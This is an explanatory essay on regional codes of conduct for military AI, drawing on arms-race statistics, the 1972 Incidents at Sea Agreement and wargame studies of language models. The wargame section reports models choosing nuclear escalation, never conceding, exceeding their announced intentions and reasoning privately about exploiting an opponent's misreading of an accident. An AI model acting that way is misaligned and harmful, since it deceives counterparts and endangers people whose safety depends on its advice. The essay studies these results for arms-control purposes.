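# Regional codes of conduct for keeping military AI competition from becoming armed conflict

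## What a regional code of conduct is and what it is meant to prevent

A regional code of conduct for military AI is a written set of rules that neighbouring or rival states accept for how their armed forces develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence. It is meant to keep competition, misreadings and technical accidents from leading to war, and it usually has no legal force. The idea and most of the evidence on whether it could work come from older arrangements for warships, troop exercises, missile launches and nuclear sites.

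Suppose two neighbouring countries claim the same stretch of sea and each patrols it with uncrewed aircraft. A pilot on shore steers one aircraft by radio, while the other follows a patrol route autonomously and chooses its own manoeuvres. One night they collide and fall into the water. In one capital, a decision-support system, which is software that gives commanders assessments, targets or recommended actions, rates the collision as a probable ramming and recommends sending armed jets. Neither government knows whether the other ordered the collision. A minister might have ordered it, or a local commander acting alone. Or perhaps nobody did, and the autonomous aircraft's software applied its rules to a situation its programmers had not anticipated.

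The autonomous aircraft and the assessment software are both military AI, which includes any AI used by armed forces, from surveillance to weapons. The term is broader than autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The patrol aircraft is unarmed but can still start a crisis. *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that an adversary who watches an autonomous system act may be unable to tell whether any human intended the act. The paper grants that the same doubt arises with human crews, who do not always follow their government's wishes. But a crew can interpret an instruction such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war", and the systems of 2021 could not.

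### Codes, treaties and the two kinds of limit

Unlike a treaty, a code of conduct normally does not bind states under international law, but a state that breaks one harms its reputation and has to deal with how its neighbours react. One example is the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, which *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) describes as a voluntary political commitment. Its members give notice before they launch ballistic missiles or space rockets, and each year they declare their policies on both.

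A confidence-building measure is a step, such as giving notice, exchanging information or hosting a visit, that makes a state's military activity easier for others to understand. A code can combine several such measures with general principles. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2024) divides them into actions to take, which create transparency or cooperation, and actions to avoid, which she calls constraints. Experts whom the institute consulted recalled that states met stern political reactions when they abruptly dropped long-standing practices, even though those practices were voluntary.

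A behavioural limit restricts what forces do. For example, the two neighbours could agree that no uncrewed aircraft may fly within ten kilometres of a disputed reef. A capability limit restricts what forces own, by number, type or performance. The neighbours could, for instance, set a ceiling of fifty armed autonomous aircraft on each side.

Most proposals for AI lean towards rules on behaviour. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, recommend informal initiatives aimed at actions that can lead to escalation, partly because they regard classical nuclear arms control as dead and doubt that a similar approach would suit AI. CNAS gives a practical reason as well, which is that a neighbour can see how a drone behaves but not its code. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute sceptical of arms control for AI, objects that AI is a general-purpose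 capability, not a class of weapon that can be counted and capped. This is a serious objection to the ceiling of fifty aircraft, but it hardly applies to the ten-kilometre rule, because anyone with a radar can check compliance.

Kühn and Williams concede that behavioural limits also have a weakness. Somebody has to decide which behaviour is responsible, and that decision serves some interests better than others. A ban on patrols by autonomous aircraft would hurt a state that bought the aircraft because it had too few sailors, and would suit a neighbour with plenty.

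### The security dilemma and three kinds of escalation

The collision is dangerous because each government already suspects the other. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. A state arms to make itself safer. Its neighbour cannot be sure the arms are for defence, so it arms too, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight.

Software worsens the security dilemma in at least one way. A rival can count ships from a satellite but cannot see what a software update has added to them, so it has reason to assume the worst. (CNAS acknowledges that AI could also have the opposite effect, if intelligence tools made military power easier to judge.) The dilemma can also cut testing short. A military that believes its rival is about to field a new system may field its own before finishing trials, and the rival may do the same. Both sides would then have more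 unreliable systems, and neither would be safer. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a possible precedent in the First World War, when competitive pressure may have sped up the introduction of poison gas.

From there a crisis can escalate deliberately, inadvertently or accidentally. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) uses this standard division in a study of how conventional uses of AI might lead to nuclear war.

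Escalation is deliberate when a government intends it. If a neighbour's autonomous systems became good enough at finding and destroying missile launchers, a government might fear losing its forces and decide to strike while it still had them.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. SIPRI's example is an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker is thinking of the conventional war, but the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

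Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority intended. For example, an autonomous patrol boat might mistake a fishing vessel for an attacker and open fire. A malfunction is the obvious cause, but escalation also counts as accidental when the boat works exactly as programmed and does something no commander would have wanted.

The collision over disputed water is awkward because it could be any of these, and the two governments have to respond before they find out which. A real case shows how widely interpretations can differ. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to attack bases of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, in an operation called Spider Web. SIPRI (2026) records that some Russian experts then raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers called for one, though there were no similar calls at the official level. The Global Challenges Foundation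 (2025) argues that the outcome could have been far worse if Moscow had read the operation as a Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces.

Moscow did not respond with nuclear weapons, and some scholars think such restraint is normal. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often choose not to escalate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American policymakers held off on retaliating after Soviet troops shot down a spy plane. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers, but no war between the United States and Iran followed. This is a good reason not to assume that every collision between drones leads to war, and Brookings adds that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-driven military crisis. A code is still useful, because leaders who want to avoid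 escalation need time, a way to reach the other side and an arrangement that lets both save face, and faster machines could leave them less time in particular.

### The dispute over the phrase "AI arms race"

Journalists and politicians often call the current competition an AI arms race. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that the press began using the phrase widely around 2015, and that scholars have no universally accepted definition of an arms race.

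Writing for CNAS in 2021, Horowitz and Scharre rejected the label "arms race" for military AI competition. They argued that AI is more like the computer or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Military spending on it was modest, and armed forces were adopting it much as they had adopted networks and information technology over several decades. Horowitz and Scharre still saw a real danger in the temptation to cut corners on safety.

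Military adoption of AI is no longer "only beginning", though that was a fair description in 2021. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Harvard study group, cites estimates that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. It also cites a forecast of $38.8 billion by 2028, which would mean growth of about a third every year. The paper lists systems already used in war: Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which process data to find targets, and software from the American company Palantir that helped Ukraine locate Russian troops.

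A world total cannot show whether this is an arms race or ordinary modernisation, because in a race governments buy in response to each other's purchases. The distinction may not matter much for the design of a code. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that the competition is not necessarily an arms race, but holds that the perception of one still affects how states behave and how far their talks get. A defence ministry that believes it is in a race will feel pressure to skip tests even if its rival is doing nothing unusual.

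### What a code can do

A regional code of conduct is useful for preventing inadvertent and accidental conflicts, in which both sides would prefer to avoid a fight but lack the means to make that clear. It can do little to stop a government that has decided on war. A code can serve five functions: limiting what forces do, giving notice, explaining how systems behave, keeping governments talking in a crisis, and finding out afterwards what happened.

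CNAS discusses closing some areas to autonomous systems, such as demilitarised zones, civilian flight paths and places where territorial claims overlap. The places that most need such a rule are also the hardest to agree on, since a government may fear that keeping its aircraft out will weaken its claim. Another possible limit is a rule that autonomous systems never fire unless fired upon. This could be stable if every state followed it, but it would not have prevented the collision, in which nobody fired. Limits also tend to fail when states can gain an advantage by breaking them. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and those rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare.

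Notice is simpler. Each neighbour tells the other before it sends autonomous aircraft into the disputed area, so that their appearance surprises nobody.

Explanation goes further, because it concerns what the aircraft will do when it meets another one. Militaries could discuss this directly, or mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. Marking is difficult because one aircraft may have several modes of operation, a state may gain from a false marking, and a signal that the other side trusts but misunderstands could do more harm than no signal. States could also explain how they test their systems, but advice that makes a rival's systems less prone to accidents also makes them better weapons. A government has to judge case by case whether it fears the accidents or the better weapons more.

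The usual tool during a crisis is a hotline, a standing communication channel between governments or militaries. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But an autonomous system that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to return. A defence minister could promise over the hotline, in good faith, to withdraw the remaining aircraft and then be unable to do so for hours. The neighbours would therefore need to agree beforehand on what an aircraft does when it loses contact and how long it can stay in the air.

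An investigation after an incident would compare flight records, radio logs and whatever the divers recover. It covers only that incident, whereas verification is the wider gathering of evidence about whether a party keeps its commitments. Puscas reproduces a useful test from a United Nations expert group on outer space, which is whether each measure specifies who should carry it out and who will be able to confirm that they did. Many general principles on "responsible" AI would fail this test. A rule about distance passes, but compliance with a rule about the aircraft's code is much harder to check, since few states will open their military software to a rival.

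### Why a region, and why not

"Regional" can refer to all the states of an area, as when 35 states on both sides of the Cold War agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to exchange information about major military activities. It can also refer to a pair of rivals, such as India and Pakistan, which have a hotline, or to a regional organisation with its own members, staff and procedures, such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). A text that suits one of these settings may fail in another. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, nonetheless wants states outside the OSCE's area to draw on its main military document.

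The best argument for a regional forum is geographic. Neighbours share the borders, straits and airspace where their forces meet, and they have less time to react. SIPRI notes that short missile flight times leave nuclear-armed neighbours such as India and Pakistan less time to decide, although fear of fallout on their own soil may also restrain them. A regional text needs fewer parties to agree, and it can name specific reefs, air corridors and duty officers' telephone numbers, which a global text cannot. Persi Paoli and colleagues add that regional organisations understand the local context and can more readily reach the people who matter. States have agreed on constraints mostly in bilateral or regional settings, which offers some support for a regional approach.

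Agreed measures can be useful even when they fail to prevent fighting. The measures India and China had agreed on for their disputed Himalayan border did not prevent the clashes of 2020. But CNAS judges that the norms these measures promoted probably reduced the number of deaths, because both sides generally kept to the practice of not using firearms.

There are also arguments against a regional code. Outside powers operate in many of the disputed areas, and a code among the coastal states does not bind their allies' navies. Alliances can also pull a distant nuclear power into a local dispute. One member may have its own AI laboratories and test ranges while another has neither, so the same duties to report and explain would affect them differently. An organisation that works by consensus, as ASEAN does, lets any member block a rule that the others want.

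Mishra and colleagues point out that smaller states that cannot afford to build their own models can now license them from private companies, and that Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their earlier bans on military use. A company on another continent is not a party to the code. If the autonomous aircraft in the collision ran on licensed software, its owner might not know why it turned left, and so could not tell the neighbour. For the code to work, the two governments would have to write a duty to explain the software's actions into their purchase contracts, and the supplier would have to accept it.

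## Do arms races and military AI make war more likely?

A code of conduct is worth negotiating only if competition in military AI raises the risk of war. The evidence comes from statistics on older arms races and from simulated crises played by language models or people. Both are indirect, but they help negotiators decide which dangers a code should address first.

### Arms races before past wars

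One old argument is that arming keeps the peace because nobody attacks a state that is ready to fight. The security dilemma suggests that arming makes war more likely. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 disputes between states to see whether those preceded by an arms race ended in war more often. He estimated how fast each side had been expanding its armed forces before the dispute, multiplied the two rates, and took a high product to mean that both had been arming quickly at the same time. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by such a race (82%), but in only three of the other 71 (4%). Wallace concluded that an arms race is at least an early warning of escalation and may well play a central role in it.

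Other researchers doubted that the difference could be so large. Diehl (1983) criticised both the index and the coding of the cases. Because the index multiplies the two countries' rates, a one-sided build-up can score as high as a race. Two countries that each expand by 10% a year score 100, but so do a country that expands by 50% and a neighbour that expands by 2%. Wallace's list also split the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, so much of the evidence came from two wars. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years after the Second World War had begun.

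Diehl then repeated the test on serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Three of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war (23%), compared with nine of the other 73 (12%). With so few cases, the gap could easily be chance. The result doesn't support the old argument either, since disputes that followed an arms race still ended in war more often.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by testing rival measures of an arms race on rival lists of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation to war was positive and statistically significant whichever measure or list she used, and it held when she removed the contested pairs from the world wars. In one of these tests, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26%), against 17 of 204 without one (8%). The risk was roughly three times as high with an arms race,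 whereas Wallace's figures implied about twenty times. Most disputes with an arms race in that test still ended without a war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

A correlation like this cannot show that the arms caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asking for tests that could tell whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. For example, two neighbours that claim the same reef may both buy warships because of that dispute and later fight over it. The warships would then predict the war without having caused it. These studies also start from disputes, so they would miss any case in which an arms race deterred two states from starting a dispute.

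What a code should contain depends partly on which explanation is right. Capability limits would help if weapons themselves push disputes towards war, but a ceiling on autonomous aircraft would change little if the quarrel over the reef drives both the arms purchases and the fighting. Rules for handling incidents make sense in either case, because they apply once a dispute has begun, which is the stage these studies measured. The studies' figures are harder to apply to AI, because they rest on visible military growth and a software update adds nothing that a historian could count.

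### Language models in simulated crises

Some of the newer evidence comes from wargames, exercises in which players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis. Since 2023 researchers have given these roles to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The worry is that a model could shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide on nuclear war. Nobody in this literature proposes that a model should make that decision, and Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of it.

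The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It had eight invented nations interact for 14 turns, with one model playing all eight. It tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and tended to have their nations build up arms against each other. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, and that stronger reasoning did not eliminate it.

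*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other side's choice. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and players did not have to do what they had announced. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached or exceeded a given level.

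| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical use in 95% of the games. This may overstate how often a weapon went off, because some of the higher levels are threats, and a model that jumped straight to one would still count. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war. Both of its wars in the last column happened because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. Gemini chose its one full nuclear war deliberately.

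Payne's results on backing down are at least as worrying as the nuclear rates. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats also usually failed to make opponents retreat, with the other side de-escalating after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

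Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much less escalation. They gave 151 written scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese developers, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nuclear threats or nuclear use made up between 8% of answers, for Baidu's ERNIE, and 23%, for the Chinese model GLM. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2% for every model.

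The format probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Payne's models had an opponent, a running tally of territory and a game to win, while those in the benchmark answered a single question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a game in which a model advises a nuclear-armed country on the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate, and launching always wins. Across nine models, launch rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the situation and the language.

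GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs in every condition but almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. In Payne's study, it reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. It therefore makes little sense to describe how escalatory GPT-5.2 is without specifying the task.

Models do not always give the same answer to the same question. In the benchmark, all five attempts agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and some answers for China cited its policy of not using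 nuclear weapons first.

The benchmark also tested whether models would recommend that a state join an agreement to limit nuclear weapons. GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 agreed in somewhat more than half of their answers. But the models could only choose to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. The high refusal rates may therefore be due more to the limited choices than to opposition to agreements.

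### Experts in the same crisis

None of those results shows whether people would have done better. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which simulated such teams. In the scenario, a US aircraft carrier and its escorts meet a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The players first recommend how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses it regardless of their advice. It misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players have to plan what to do next.

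The models and the experts behaved alike on about half of the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models matched them less often. Some of the differences were towards restraint, as all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. The president's priorities were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order, yet adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels.

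The simulated discussions were poor. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" among the imaginary advisers, whereas a real national security team is useful partly because someone in it objects. The results hardly changed when the researchers made all the advisers pacifists or all of them aggressive sociopaths.

The researchers told some of the human teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well its crew had trained. Neither made a significant difference to what the experts recommended, but China's posture after the misfire did. Many proposed codes of conduct would have states tell each other how reliable their systems are, and this result gives some reason to doubt that such information changes decisions in a crisis. With only 48 teams, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

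These games are better evidence about software than about governments. If a model gives contradictory advice on a short written question, a defence ministry has good reason to distrust it in a real crisis, where the information is worse. But no game can establish the probability of war, and real leaders have more to lose than simulated players do. Lin-Greenberg gives examples of governments that chose not to retaliate, whereas no model in Payne's tournament conceded anything. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also cautions that the world has only 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and human restraint may be more fragile than it looks.

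The problem also predates language models. Lamparth and colleagues recall that early attempts by the US military to replace human players with computer models led to more "rational" play and more nuclear use. The recent results all come from particular versions of particular models, so a military system with its own instructions, documents and tools might behave quite differently.

### How AI could raise or lower the risk

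**Speed.** Some Chinese scholars write about a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans about "hyperwar", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to control. CNAS warns that a minor accident could then grow into a catastrophe before anyone could intervene, and that each side might hand more decisions to machines only because it expects the other to. These warnings are about the future, and none of the games tested them directly.

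The closest evidence on speed comes from games with deadlines. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 escalated far more in games with a time limit and won 75% of them, compared with none of its open-ended games. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, however, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. A deadline also differs from machine speed because it makes a loss final without necessarily leaving less time to think. This is therefore only weak evidence that speed increases escalation. A hotline would be little use in an exchange that lasts seconds, so a code deals with speed through its limits on behaviour, such as a minimum distance between autonomous aircraft or a ban on firing first.

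The case that military AI increases escalation is stronger for misread signals. At least one accident occurred in 86% of Payne's games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and the opponent saw an attack. Some models then wrote in their private reasoning that they could exploit the mistake, because the opponent would now think they were more reckless than they were. A government might be tempted to do the same, and an inquiry after an incident can only work if the state responsible would rather admit a malfunction than benefit from looking dangerous.

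Communication seems to make war less likely. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two models chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. The best result for a player was attacking a passive opponent, followed by peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. There were 320 games, played by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. This fell to 42.5% when the players could send each other non-binding messages. Adding a third player raised it to 81.3%, which is discouraging for regions with several rivals. When the players knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war.

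Almost all of these wars, with or without messages, began in the first period, before either player could read a message from the other. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from knowing that a channel existed, and not much from what anyone wrote. If the same were true of governments, they would have a reason to set up a hotline well before a crisis, even if they rarely use it, but Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states. The wars that still happened with messaging were also more often one-sided, with one player attacking while the other held back, so talking left some players exposed. Payne's models announced their intentions on every turn and still escalated. Claude was fairly reliable at lower levels of escalation, but in the nuclear range it usually went further than it had announced.

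Rivera and colleagues fear that officers who depend on a model's advice will come to follow it with little thought, so that the model in effect decides. This is plausible, but none of these experiments gave a model's recommendation to a person who then had to decide. It is also unclear whether the advice would make escalation more or less likely. An officer who followed it blindly might hold fire for longer than an expert would, or might threaten a nuclear strike that no human adviser had suggested.

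The experiments do establish that the advice is unstable, and that it can vary with language, which is an extra problem for a region with several languages. In one scenario of Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, but it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up experiment, the prompt stayed in English and only the instruction about which language to reason in changed. The launch rate fell from 93% with English reasoning to 37% with Japanese. Switching languages is not a general remedy, because five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Still, two neighbouring countries could license the same model, use it in their own languages and receive different advice about the same collision.

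A code can help here by having states explain how they test their decision-support systems. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the order of the answers and changing the country involved. Neighbours could promise to run these tests in every language their officers use and to tell each other that they had done so, without having to reveal the software.

An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to kill or capture, so its owner may feel less pressure to retaliate when it goes down. That would lower the risk of any single incident. But a government that expects no casualties may send more aircraft to more dangerous places, and the other side may be more willing to shoot at them. CNAS argues that AI could change how much risk leaders accept, either because they think fewer lives are at stake or because they see the machines as uniquely dangerous. It notes that drones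 have already been involved in escalatory incidents from the East China Sea to the Strait of Hormuz.

Whether uncrewed patrols raise the overall risk of fighting depends on how many more incidents they cause and how much less likely each one is to escalate. The games with language models measured neither. Suppose the switch to uncrewed patrols halves the chance that an incident leads to fighting but triples the number of incidents. The overall risk then rises by half. A code can reduce the number of incidents by requiring notice before patrols and limiting where they may go. It should also avoid treating the loss of a machine as trivial, since a state that believes it can shoot down drones without consequences will probably shoot down more of them.

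CNAS thinks intelligence tools could have a calming effect, but this depends on governments foreseeing how a war would end and deciding not to fight it. None of the games tested whether governments would do so. Notice and exchanges of information would support the calming effect, but they would not reassure a state that fears for its missile launchers.

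## Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

American and Soviet warships followed each other at close range for much of the Cold War, and from 1972 the Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for these encounters. The main proposals for uncrewed craft build on that agreement. It limited how ships and aircraft behaved, but not what each navy owned, and it lasted through several periods of open hostility between the two governments.

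### The 1972 agreement, clause by clause

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet planes flew close to one another, ships bumped, and both sides made threatening movements, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The historian David Winkler attributes these incidents to the growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban missile crisis and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets into the same waters, according to an article for the US Naval Institute. Washington proposed talks in spring 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

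Under the agreement, ships must follow the ordinary collision regulations, which also apply to merchant vessels, and remain well clear of each other. They must not hinder the other side's formations and must avoid manoeuvring in busy shipping lanes. The collision regulations were not written for surveillance, so the agreement adds a rule for ships that shadow others. These ships must "stay at a distance which avoids the risk of collision" and must not embarrass or endanger the ships they are watching (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*).

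Other clauses ban acts that look like the start of an attack. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. A captain who sees a missile launcher swing round cannot know whether it is a drill, and American rules of engagement oblige captains to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

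Ships manoeuvring near each other signal their intentions by flag, light or radio. In 1974 the two navies added their own code for messages that the international signal book lacked. Ships also warn others when submarines are exercising nearby, and each government normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

Under the agreement, the navies exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies. Delegations also meet once a year to review the incidents and address problems the drafters did not foresee.

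The Soviet side wanted the text to set minimum distances in metres. The Americans refused, preferring general rules of good seamanship, and Moscow gave way on the understanding that the parties could return to the question. Russian officials raised it again in 2016 and 2017. The Naval Institute's article leans towards the Russian view, since radar and satellite navigation now make distance easy to measure. Autonomous craft strengthen that case because a programmer has to enter a number for what an experienced officer can judge as "embarrassing" another ship.

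The agreement also has gaps. It covers submarines only on the surface, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the Americans insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. It applies only beyond the territorial sea. The US Navy's 2008 instruction to American forces, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements*, applies the rules to the US Coast Guard but lists only naval ships and naval auxiliaries on the Russian side.

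### Compliance without inspectors

The agreement needed no inspectors because the victim of a breach saw it happen. A captain who had just dodged a Soviet destroyer knew that it had broken a rule. Neither navy had to count the other's ships, since the danger came from how crews handled them. A limit on fleet size would have been far harder to negotiate while the Soviet navy was expanding.

The navies needed evidence that would hold up in front of the other delegation. The US Navy's instruction calls for a written chronology, charts and pictures within 15 working days. It lists narrated video as by far the most convincing evidence, preferably with part of the reporting ship in the foreground to show the distance. To prove that a crew aimed a gun, the video has to show the gun moving. American units must also file reports when the Russians accuse them. Officers may raise an incident with the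 Russian attaché soon afterwards, which under the instruction does not count as a diplomatic protest. The two navies can therefore argue about a near miss without committing their governments to a public dispute.

The agreement came under strain in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) writes that an American landing ship, the Harlan County, went to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States alleged six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and two more later that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that Moscow could then call the agreement broken and demand a new negotiation, and that the meeting was the place to seek redress. The Americans attended but declined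 the lavish social programme, and their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The meetings seem to have changed behaviour on both sides. US Navy Secretary John Lehman reported in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets disliked how American fighters approached their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

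### Whether incidents became rarer

In 1985 Lehman said the frequency of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and ...". This is a judgment rather than a count, and Lehman was in charge of one of the two navies. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), which draws on a 1985 study by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, also says the agreement made collisions and near-collisions less frequent and less severe but did not end them.

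Other changes in those years may also have reduced incidents. If the Vietnam War had helped to crowd the two fleets together, the American withdrawal in 1973 would have reduced incidents without any agreement. The détente of the early 1970s may also have made captains more careful. But Lehman still saw far fewer incidents in 1985 than in the 1960s, even though détente was over by 1980 and the Soviet fleet had grown. The agreement probably accounts for some of the decline, though it is impossible to say how much. Even a proper count would depend on what crews chose to report. In a 2022 message, the US Navy warned its units that they were underreporting incidents with Russia and that this weakened its position at the annual consultations.

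CNAS lists Soviet warships "shouldering" American ones in the 1980s as an example of a broken agreement, but the best-known case, in the Black Sea in 1988, fits that description poorly. According to the Naval Institute's article, it happened in Soviet territorial waters, which American ships had entered to exercise a right of passage. The 1972 agreement does not apply there, so the case is better evidence of a gap in the agreement than of a breach. Washington and Moscow later negotiated a common interpretation of the right of passage. In 1989 they also signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, modelled on the 1972 one, which covers land and territorial waters. It deals with accidental entry into the other's territory, harmful use of lasers, interference with command networks and hazardous conduct in "special caution areas".

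After Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014, dangerous encounters became common again. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made several low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. In February 2017 another flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. The US Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea*, a blog post, concludes that the agreement in its current form cannot prevent such encounters. Yet the two sides kept discussing them. EUCOM's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, from the American military command for Europe, describes Russian intercepts as a typical topic at the annual reviews. The US Navy (2021) recorded a review in Moscow in May 2021, though some earlier reviews had been years apart.

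Several of Washington's allies copied the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists Greece, Portugal and Turkey among them. Turkey's agreement with Russia took effect in 2008. A British treaty of the same type, in the foreign ministry's collection (FCDO, 1987), requires a shadowing ship to take "positive early action" to stay out of the way.

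### The Pacific codes of 2014

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea brought a similar approach to many states at once. Western Pacific navies worked out the code, which is not legally binding, at their biennial symposium and adopted it in 2014. That year the American and Chinese defence ministries also signed a memorandum on safe encounters, which refers to the code for its rules of behaviour. They added a supplement on encounters between aircraft in 2015. Unlike the 1972 agreement, the memorandum is between ministries rather than governments.

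The code covers only navies, so it leaves out the coast guards that do much of the enforcement of claims in the South China Sea. Disputed waters are a further problem. American and Soviet captains could usually agree that they were on the high seas, but Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, expects China to treat the Taiwan Strait and the area inside the line it draws around most of the South China Sea as its own waters if an incident happens there. A government that takes this view will blame the foreign ship, however politely its crew behaves.

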